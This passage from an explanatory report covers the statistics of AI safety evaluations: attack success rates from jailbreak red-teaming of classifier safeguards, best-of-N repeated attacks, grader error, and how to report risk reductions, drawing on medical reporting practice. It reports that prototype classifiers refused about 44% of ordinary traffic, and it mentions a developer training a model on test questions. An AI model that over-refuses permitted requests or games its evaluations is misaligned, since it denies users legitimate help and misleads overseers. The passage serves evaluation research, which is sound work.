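The baseline was high partly because the researchers removed every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model with no safety training. If those prompts would also have failed against the other systems, keeping them would have lowered both rates by the same factor. The reduction would still be 95%, but the percentage-point change would be smaller.

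Another test by Sharma and colleagues shows how much the result depends on the baseline model. They used a random tenth of the prompts from an earlier red-teaming program and added one layer of protection at a time.

| Protection | Attack success rate | Reduction from the row above | Log change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 16% | – | – |
| Safety training | about 14% | 13% | −0.134 |
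| Safety training and input classifier | 2% | 86% | −1.946 |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% | 75% | −1.386 |

Anthropic could describe the last row as a 75%, 96% or 97% reduction, depending on whether the baseline is the row above it, the safety-trained model or the unprotected model. All four rates come from the same prompts, so the log changes can be added.

These prototype classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A system that refused everything would reduce harmful outputs by 100%, so a reduction means little without the rate of unnecessary refusals. The improved classifiers in the 86% test raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points.

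For later versions, the baseline fell close to zero and Anthropic changed the measure. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities" by the number of queries that red-teamers sent. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Model protected | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries |
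|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Production version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The rate fell by 73% from the first row to the last. Despite nearly 200,000 queries, the new rate depends on a single vulnerability, and a second one would have cut the reduction to 46%. If the queries were independent, the 95% interval would run from a 96% reduction to a 106% increase. Even if the two systems were equally secure, there would be about a 15% chance of finding at most 1 of the 14 vulnerabilities in the new one.

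The tests also differed. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of protected model matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection. But they also changed the questions and the payments to red-teamers after testing the exchange classifier. Expert testers outside the payment program found jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade that worked on all the questions, and the count of five excludes them. There is therefore only suggestive evidence, at best, that the production version is safer than the last generation, though there is strong evidence that classifiers greatly outperform safety training alone.

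### When can two attack success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together enough for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities would support the conclusion if we knew them exactly. The second, measurement validity, is that the measured rates estimate those probabilities well. They liken violating the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a mismatch that a larger trial wouldn't fix.

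A published comparison of two attack methods on Meta's Llama 2 reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the 89% method, the testers generated 392 replies to each prompt and judged the most promising one. For the other, they generated one reply per prompt. If a single reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 prompts from another study to a Llama 2 model without a jailbreak to see how much repetition alone can do. The original study had reported a 31% success rate with one reply per prompt. With 50 replies per prompt and a setting that makes replies more random, at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies' graders weren't identical, so the comparison is approximate.

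Some of those 160 prompts also weren't harmful. The "Adult Content" category included a question about how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts about political activities and judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two wouldn't. A model that learned to refuse all ten would appear safer, but some of its refusals would be mistakes.

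Grader errors can break the second condition even when the grader is equally accurate for both models. In one of the paper's examples, attacks on each of two systems succeed half the time, and the grader judges 80% of each system's replies correctly. It catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures for one system, compared with 90% and 30% for the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. If the true rate were 0.1% for both systems, the measured rates would be about 16% and 30%.

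Most of these examples come from academic comparisons of attack methods. A developer who runs the same set of prompts on an old model and a new one avoids the mismatch in attempts, but identical procedures don't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a developer who trains the new version on the test questions, which makes the test useless for comparing the versions. They add that a fair comparison may need different procedures, for example when measuring toxic speech in both English and French.

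They recommend that testers define what they are measuring, compare only matching quantities, check that the prompts are really harmful, and report the grader's accuracy separately for each model. The last recommendation is the hardest to follow when harmful outputs are rare, because testers need many of them to measure how often the grader misses one.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt on a prompt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table shows the effect of a safeguard that halves p from 1% to 0.5%.

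| Attempts | Success without safeguard | Success with safeguard | Percent change | Percentage-point change | Log change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | −50% | −0.5 | −0.693 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.9% | −49% | −4.7 | −0.671 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 39.4% | −38% | −24.0 | −0.475 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 99.3% | −0.7% | −0.7 | −0.007 |

The safeguard is the same in every row. With one attempt, the baseline is near zero and the safeguard halves the risk, but against an attacker who can try 1,000 times, it makes almost no difference. The percentage-point change is largest at around 100 attempts and small at both 1 and 1,000.

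The percent change stays close to −50% as long as k × p is well below 1. If p were 0.001%, halving it would cut the success rate within 1,000 attempts from about 1% to about 0.5%.

A report can also describe the safeguard by the number of attempts an attacker needs. If attempts are independent, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so halving p from 1% to 0.5% doubles the average from 100 to 200. This may matter a lot if each attempt costs money or risks an account ban, and very little if attempts are free. Attempts aren't always independent, since an attacker may learn from failures.

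### Prompts of unequal difficulty

The table assumes that every prompt is equally likely to succeed. At the opposite extreme, one prompt in 100 always succeeds and the rest never do. The success rate is again 1% with a single attempt, but it stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes. If a safeguard cuts the working prompt's chance of success to 50%, the single-attempt rate falls by half, but the prompt will still almost certainly succeed within ten attempts.

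Real prompts lie between these extremes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, set its shape, and its average is α/(α + β). The success rate after N attempts follows in four steps.

1. If a prompt succeeds with probability θ per attempt, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − θ)^N.
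2. The beta distribution gives θ a density proportional to θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1). Multiplying this by (1 − θ)^N just adds N to the second exponent.
3. The average chance that all N attempts fail is therefore B(α, β + N) / B(α, β), where B is the beta function, the constant that makes the density's total equal 1.
4. For large N, this is close to C × N^(−α), where C depends only on α and β. The success rate is about 1 − C × N^(−α).

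When prompts are equally difficult, the share that has never succeeded shrinks by a constant factor with each attempt. Under the beta model it shrinks much more slowly, because the remaining prompts are increasingly the hard ones. A small α means many prompts with a success probability near zero and a slow rise. (Feng and colleagues at one point describe α the other way round, but their formula and results support this reading.)

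The next table compares prompts that all have the same success probability with prompts whose probabilities follow a beta distribution with the same average. The distribution has α = 0.5 and β = 49.5 without the safeguard, and α = 0.5 and β = 99.5 with it, so the safeguard roughly halves every prompt's success probability.

| Attempts per prompt | Equal prompts | Reduction | Unequal prompts | Reduction |
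|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 0.5% | 50% | 1% to 0.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 9.6% to 4.9% | 49% | 8.8% to 4.7% | 47% |
| 100 | 63.4% to 39.4% | 38% | 42.6% to 29.4% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% to 99.3% | 0.7% | 78.3% to 70.0% | 11% |

With unequal prompts, the reduction is smaller at 100 attempts but larger at 1,000, because many hard prompts still haven't succeeded.

A safeguard could also halve the single-attempt rate by making half of the prompts fail every time and leaving the others unchanged. The reduction would then be 50% at any number of attempts. This safeguard is far better against a persistent attacker than one that halves every prompt's chance of success, but a single-attempt test can't distinguish the two. Feng and colleagues allow for prompts that never succeed in an extension of their model, in which the success rate levels off below 100%.

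To check the model, Feng and colleagues tested 159 harmful requests across all 12 combinations of three attack methods, two AI models and two graders. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for repeated attempts, was off by 12.04 points.

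The simpler method does badly because it assigns a zero chance of success to any request that fails in all 100 attempts. If a request has a 0.3% chance of success per attempt, there is a 74% chance that all 100 attempts fail, but a 95% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds.

The beta distribution passed a statistical check in 9 of the 12 combinations. It is a convenient approximation, and the fitted α and β apply only to the requests, attack method, model and grader that produced them. The study did not test the year's leading models or compare results before and after the introduction of a safeguard.

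Its results still show that the number of attempts can reverse a comparison between two models. For one attack method and one grader, the fitted values imply single-attempt success rates of about 15% for GPT-4.1-mini and 5% for Llama-3.1-8B, so Llama's was 64% lower. But within 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded on 92.6% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini and 97.6% of requests to Llama. With the other grader, Llama's single-attempt rate was again much lower, but the two models' rates within 1,000 attempts were almost the same, at 88.6% and 88.0%.

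## Do percentage points avoid the problem?

A percentage-point change comes from subtraction, so it can be calculated even when a rate is zero. A fall from 3 to 0 harmful outputs in 1,000 prompts is a change of −0.3 points, and a rise from 0 to 3 is +0.3 points. But a change of 0.01 points looks trivial whether the outputs are crude jokes or weapons instructions, and whether the model has a thousand conversations or a billion.

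### What subtraction makes easier

Percentage-point changes add up over time. If a rate falls from 0.4% to 0.2% and then to 0.1%, the changes are −0.2 and −0.1 points, which sum to the total change of −0.3 points. They also average correctly across categories with equal numbers of prompts. In the hate speech and weapons example, the changes are −20 and +0.2 points. Their mean, −9.9 points, equals the change in the overall rate, from 20.05% to 10.15%.

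Percentage-point reductions can't be added together when a developer tests each safeguard separately. If an unprotected model produces harmful outputs 0.4% of the time, a filter that halves the rate removes 0.2 points and one that stops 90% of harmful outputs removes 0.36. The sum is 0.56 points, which is more than the original rate.

Confidence intervals are also easier to calculate for a difference than for a ratio when a count is zero, because a difference needs no continuity correction. The table shows intervals for the difference between two rates, calculated with the score method used earlier for rate ratios.

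| Harmful outputs in 1,000 prompts | Point change | 95% interval | Interval per billion such prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | −0.3 | −0.9 to +0.2 | 9 million fewer to 2 million more |
| 3 to 0 | −0.3 | −0.9 to +0.1 | 9 million fewer to 1 million more |
| 0 to 3 | +0.3 | −0.1 to +0.9 | 1 million fewer to 9 million more |
| 0 to 0 | 0 | −0.4 to +0.4 | 4 million fewer to 4 million more |

In the bottom row, the rate ratio could be anything from zero to infinity, but the change is probably no more than 0.4 percentage points in either direction. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to check that an update did no serious damage. The last column shows why it may not be enough for a popular product.

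Medical researchers sometimes choose differences for this reason. *Oral anticoagulation discontinuation after atrial fibrillation ablation*, a review of trials in which patients stopped taking blood thinners after a heart procedure, uses the risk difference as its main measure. It explains that differences stay stable when events are few or absent, while ratios can look inflated.

### From points to harmful outputs avoided

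The number of harmful outputs avoided is the number of conversations multiplied by the fall in the rate. A fall from 0.02% to 0.01% is 0.01 percentage points, or 0.0001 as a proportion, which means one harmful output avoided per 10,000 conversations, or 100,000 per billion.

| Fall in the rate | Relative reduction | Point change | Harmful outputs avoided per billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
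| 2% to 1% | 50% | −1 | 10 million |
| 0.02% to 0.01% | 50% | −0.01 | 100,000 |
| 20% to 19.99% | 0.05% | −0.01 | 100,000 |

The conversion assumes that real conversations resemble the test prompts, which they often don't. Suppose the 0.01-point fall came from tests on dangerous requests, but only one real conversation in 1,000 contains such a request and the rest never produce harmful outputs. The update would then avoid 100 harmful outputs per billion conversations instead of 100,000.

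Reporting in percentage points also doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a developer would need about 235,000 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.02% to 0.01%.

Doctors often invert the difference to get the "number needed to treat", the number of patients who must take a drug for one of them to benefit. For a fall from 0.02% to 0.01%, the equivalent is 10,000 conversations per harmful output avoided. This calculation again divides by a number near zero. For the fall from 4 to 1, the estimate is one harmful output avoided per 333 prompts. But the interval for the percentage-point change includes zero, so the true figure could be one avoided per 110 prompts, none avoided, or one extra harmful output per 500 prompts.

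### What a small number hides

A rise from 0.01% to 0.02% and a rise from 20% to 20.01% are both +0.01 points, and both add 100,000 harmful outputs per billion conversations. Someone who cares only about the total should treat them alike. But an engineer should investigate the first urgently, because a doubling suggests that a safeguard has broken, while the second could have many minor causes.

Epidemiologists have a similar tradition of using ratios to judge whether something causes a disease and differences to judge how much it matters for public health. Poole, in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*, traces both habits to a 1959 paper by Cornfield and colleagues and complains that researchers have passed them on without much thought. Using the two measures this way still seems reasonable for AI developers, as long as they publish enough data for readers to calculate both.

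Percentage-point changes also make steady progress look as if it is slowing down. If each new model gives 75% fewer harmful outputs than the last, a rate of 40% falls to 10%, then 2.5%, then about 0.6%. These are drops of 30, 7.5 and about 1.9 points. The shrinking drops correctly reflect that fewer harmful outputs are left to remove, but they are a poor measure of how good each round of safety work was.

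A percentage-point change measured in one setting can also give absurd predictions in another. A filter that stops three quarters of harmful outputs cuts a rate of 0.4% to 0.1%, or by 0.3 points. A developer who expected it to remove 0.3 points everywhere would predict that it cuts a rate of 40% to 39.7%, and a rate of 0.1% to −0.2%.

When an update adds a new fault, the percentage-point change can be nearly the same across low baselines while the rate ratio varies widely. Suppose a bug causes a harmful output in one conversation in 1,000, whatever the model would otherwise have done. It adds about 0.1 percentage points to any low baseline, but the rate ratio is 2 if the baseline is 0.1% and 11 if it is 0.01%.

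### Which measure stays more constant?

Medical researchers can use large collections of trials to check whether ratios or differences vary less between groups of patients. *Empirical evidence about inconsistency among studies in a pair‐wise meta‐analysis* (Rhodes, Turner and Higgins, 2015) analysed 3,873 meta-analyses of yes-or-no outcomes. It measured inconsistency with I², the share of the variation between studies' results that chance doesn't explain. Risk differences were the most inconsistent on average, while risk ratios and odds ratios were about equally consistent.

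*Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes of the risk difference* (Zhao, Slate and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in a larger sample of 64,929 meta-analyses. Risk differences were more inconsistent than the ratios in about 40% of them and less inconsistent in about 10% to 15%. Zhao and colleagues call this supporting evidence rather than a firm conclusion, partly because I² is unreliable when there are few studies or events are rare.

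Shrier, Poole and Vanderweele, in *Is the risk difference really a more heterogeneous measure?*, objected to earlier surveys that counted how often a statistical test rejected a constant effect. The test may be better at detecting variation in differences than in ratios.

Suppose a developer tests a filter on two AI models, with 1,000 prompts each and baselines of 0.4% and 40%. If the filter always stops three quarters of harmful outputs, the point changes are −0.3 and −30, and a statistical test will easily detect that they differ. If it always removes 0.3 points instead, the ratios are 0.25 and 0.99. But the first ratio comes from only five harmful outputs, four without the filter and one with it, and its interval of 0.04 to 1.66 includes the second ratio. A statistical test would fail to detect that the ratios differ, and a survey of many such tests would make ratios look more constant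 than they are.

Schmidt, Dudbridge and Groenwold (2018) agreed with this criticism but replied that there are also theoretical reasons to expect odds ratios to be more constant. For example, an odds ratio of 0.25 is possible from any baseline between 0% and 100%, while a fall of 0.3 percentage points is impossible from a baseline of 0.1%. Wang (2022), in *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations*, answered that such arguments don't establish that a measure is constant, because an effect that could take the same value everywhere may still vary.

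Even if a safeguard's risk ratio is constant for each type of harm, its overall risk ratio may change. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) shows that the overall risk ratio in a population depends on the baseline risks of the people in it. Suppose a filter stops 90% of hate speech and 50% of harmful replies about weapons, and a test has equal numbers of prompts about each. If both baselines are 1%, the filter removes 70% of harmful outputs. If the baseline for weapons is only 0.1%, the same filter removes 86%.

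Ratios have a clearer advantage when tests differ in length. *Estimation of Effect Heterogeneity in Rare Events Meta-Analysis* notes that a difference depends on how long a study runs, while a ratio doesn't, provided that both groups are followed for the same time. Similarly, if harmful outputs are rare and equally likely at each turn, doubling the length of test conversations roughly doubles both models' rates and the percentage-point change between them, but leaves the ratio almost unchanged.

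On balance, the medical evidence modestly favours ratios for predicting an effect in a new setting. That evidence may not apply to AI safeguards, which can fail in ways that drugs don't. A developer can check whether it does by running the same safeguard on several models with different baseline rates, which is much cheaper than running several drug trials.

### The contraceptive-pill warning

The best-known example of a misleading relative change is a British health warning. In October 1995, the UK Committee on Safety of Medicines announced that newer, third-generation contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots compared with older pills. According to *Knowing Your Chances*, by Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues, the warning went to 190,000 doctors, pharmacists and health officials, and to the media. The risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000, a relative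 increase of 100% and an absolute increase of about 0.014 percentage points.

Many women stopped taking the pill. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, an estimated 13,000 extra abortions and a similar number of extra births followed in England and Wales in the next year. Pregnancy and abortion also carry a higher risk of blood clots than the newer pills did. The Independent reported that, according to official figures, the abortion rate rose from 14.5 per 1,000 women in October 1995 to 16 per 1,000 in June 1996.

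A rise after the warning could have had other causes. Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health information and health outcomes*, tried to isolate the warning's effect by comparing conceptions, abortions and births on either side of the announcement date. In the five months after the warning, conceptions rose by more than 7%, abortions by more than 9% and births by 6% to 7%. Most of the effect was among women under 25 or of lower socioeconomic status.

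Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that the authorities could have avoided the panic by giving the absolute risk. This is plausible, but the episode can't prove it, because nobody gave a comparable group of women the absolute figures instead. The doubling was also important for some purposes, since it would mean about 143 extra blood clots among a million users.

The warning may also have had a more basic fault, because Del Bono and colleagues say that later research disproved the doubling. If so, "2 in 7,000 instead of 1 in 7,000" would have been less alarming but also false. Similarly, a developer who replaces "harmful outputs doubled" with "harmful outputs rose by 0.1 points" still needs good evidence that they rose at all.

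### How the format changes people's judgement

Experiments give better evidence about formats than the pill warning does. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 review by Akl and colleagues, combined 35 studies that made 83 comparisons. The studies gave people the same facts in different forms, such as "cuts the risk of fracture by 50%" or "5% fewer people would have a fracture".

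Each result in the table is a standardized mean difference, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A positive number means the first format scored higher.

| Formats compared | Understanding | Perceived size of the benefit | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction against absolute reduction | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) |
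| Relative reduction against number needed to treat | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) |
| Absolute reduction against number needed to treat | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) | little or no difference |

People shown a relative reduction thought the benefit was larger and were more persuaded by it than people shown an absolute reduction, but they understood it no better. The difference in persuasiveness was 0.66 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person shown the relative reduction was more persuaded than about 75% of those shown the absolute one.

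Professional training didn't seem to help. Cochrane found no overall difference between health professionals and consumers. In a study of Danish general practitioners cited by Gigerenzer and colleagues, 91% would recommend a drug when they saw its relative risk reduction, and 63% would when they saw the absolute reduction.

People understood the number needed to treat least well, so "3 fewer harmful outputs per 1,000 prompts" is probably better than "one harmful output avoided per 333 prompts". People also understood medical test results better as whole-number frequencies, such as "100 of 1,000 people", than as percentages, with a standardized difference of 0.69 (0.45 to 0.93). Frequencies could also help explain grader errors, because "of 15 flagged replies, 5 were harmful" is the same kind of statement as "of 10 women with a positive mammogram, 1 has cancer".

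Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate. None of the studies measured what people went on to do, and none involved policy makers, who are among the main readers of AI safety reports. The review concludes that relative numbers alone make it hard to weigh benefits against harms, but not that absolute numbers lead to better decisions.

Mixing relative and absolute figures can be worse than using either alone. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a leaflet about hormone replacement therapy that gave the benefit in relative terms (a reduction in colorectal cancer of "more than 50 percent") and the harm in absolute terms (an increase in breast cancer of 0.6%, or 6 in 1,000). The reduction in colorectal cancer was less than 6 in 1,000, so the therapy caused more cancers than it prevented. In a 2003 study, 60 of 80 women who read the leaflet concluded the opposite. An AI developer would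 make the same mistake by announcing a 75% reduction in harmful outputs and an increase of only 0.4 percentage points in unnecessary refusals.

Companies selling a product have an obvious reason to prefer relative numbers. *Quality of Pharmaceutical Advertisements in Medical Journals* reviewed studies of drug advertising. In three of them, only 1 of 549 advertisements gave an absolute risk reduction, although most gave neither absolute nor relative results. Gigerenzer and colleagues reproduce an advertisement for the cholesterol drug Lipitor that claimed a 48% reduction in strokes. The stroke rate fell from 2.8% to 1.5% over four years, a drop of 1.3 percentage points.

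Researchers can also use the format to impress people. Gigerenzer and colleagues' longer review, *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (2007), says many people don't realise that a 25% reduction in deaths from breast cancer with mammography screening means 1 fewer death per 1,000 women. The review attributes this to confusing presentation as well as a lack of statistical training, so better reporting should help even readers who never learn statistics.

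### Medicine's rule: report both

The CONSORT guidelines for reporting randomised medical trials require both formats. For every main outcome with a yes-or-no answer, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* asks researchers to report a relative effect and an absolute effect, each with a confidence interval, along with the number of people in each group and the number who had the outcome. It asks for both effects because neither alone gives "a complete picture of the effect and its implications".

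Its model example is a trial of early and delayed treatment for premature babies:

| | Early treatment | Delayed treatment | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Risk difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies who died or still needed oxygen | 429 of 1,344 (31.9%) | 514 of 1,346 (38.2%) | 0.84 (0.75 to 0.93) | −6.3 (−9.9 to −2.7) |

An extension of the guidelines, *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, gives a reason for each half of the rule. Relative effects are generally more stable across baselines, so they are more useful for predicting effects elsewhere. But when an outcome is rare, a relative effect on its own can lead readers to overestimate the benefit.

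CONSORT also warns against the common error of giving a separate interval for each group instead of one for the difference between them. Anthropic's system cards do this when they print a margin of error beside each model's rate. The margins are still useful, but readers have to do more work to find out how uncertain the change is.

For outcomes too rare to analyse properly, such as some side effects, CONSORT accepts that researchers may prefer to describe the data without a formal test. A safety report comparing 4 harmful outputs with 1 could do the same, but it would still have to give both counts.

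Many trials break the rule. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* found that only 8% of the trial reports it reviewed gave both relative and absolute effects with confidence intervals. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* puts the figure at 8% to 20% across several reviews, and reports that when researchers leave one out, it is usually the absolute effect.

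*Current practice* suggests that the rule may be too strict. If a report gives the event rate in each group, either kind of effect is arguably enough, because readers can work out the other. This is right about the estimates, and reporting the rates with one effect would already be a large improvement on safety announcements that give only a percentage, or on Google's older model cards, which give point changes without rates. But readers need some statistics to work out the second interval from the rates and the first interval, so a developer who has the counts may as well publish both intervals.

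### Guidance for AI evaluations

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft voluntary practices for AI testing, which it introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. One of the draft's three parts covers how to analyze and report results. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, the draft recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims.

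A second NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different kinds of performance and misstate uncertainty. In a trial with 22 language models and 3 benchmarks, NIST used a statistical model that also estimates each question's difficulty. This model measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods did. Such a model could help when some harmful prompts are much more likely to succeed than others, but it would have little information to use if a test produced only five harmful outputs.

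The UK and the US also belong to an international network of government AI testers, along with the EU and seven other countries. In July 2026 it published a guide for outside evaluators, International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Several of its recommendations would improve a comparison of harmful-output rates:

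- Define what the test measures before running it.
- Use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model.
- Check an automated grader against human judgement on a representative sample of replies.
- Choose enough test items for the result to be informative, with a power analysis if possible.
- Record every change to the prompts or scoring, and how it affected the results.

However, the guide mostly covers tests of what a model can do. It excludes red teaming, tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. A developer could therefore follow the whole guide and still announce a 75% reduction without giving a rate.

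The network notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility. This requirement covers the quality of the test, not how a company reports a change. Academic work comes closest to the advice a safety comparison needs. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues require the grader's accuracy to be reported separately for each model.

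CONSORT's rule would be easy to copy. It needs no new research, and a developer who has calculated a percentage reduction already has the numbers the rule requires.

### Rewriting "harmful outputs fell 75%"

Suppose a developer wants to announce a 75% reduction after the test in which harmful outputs fell from 4 to 1. A full report could read as follows (the details about the prompts and grading are invented for this example).

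> The new model gave 1 harmful output in 1,000 prompts (0.1%), compared with 4 in 1,000 (0.4%) for the old model. The change is −0.3 percentage points (95% interval −0.9 to +0.2), and the rate ratio is 0.25 (0.04 to 1.66). The test is too small to show whether the new model is safer. The company drew the prompts at random from 50,000 harmful requests that contractors wrote before either model existed. Each model answered every prompt once, with the system prompt from the company's app. No prompt led to a harmful output from both models. An automated grader flagged 9 replies from the old model and 6 from the new one. Two reviewers then read all 2,000 replies without knowing which model wrote them. They judged 5 of the flagged replies from each model to be harmless, and found no harmful replies that the grader had missed.

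The last paragraph matters because the automated grader alone would have shown a 33% reduction, from 9 to 6, but the same change in percentage points.

Reading all 2,000 replies is worth the effort in a test this small. If the reviewers had read only 300 unflagged replies from each model and found nothing harmful, then by the rule of three, up to 1% of the unflagged replies could still be harmful. That is about 10 missed replies per model, more than the grader caught.

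The sentence about overlapping prompts tells readers that the intervals don't need adjusting for paired results.

A one-sentence announcement could say, "Harmful outputs fell from 4 to 1 in 1,000 test prompts, which could be chance." If the developer ran 10,000 prompts per model and counted 40 and 10 harmful outputs, the intervals would be −0.45 to −0.17 percentage points for the difference and 0.13 to 0.49 for the ratio. The announcement could then say, "Harmful outputs fell by about 75%, from 40 to 10 in 10,000 test prompts."
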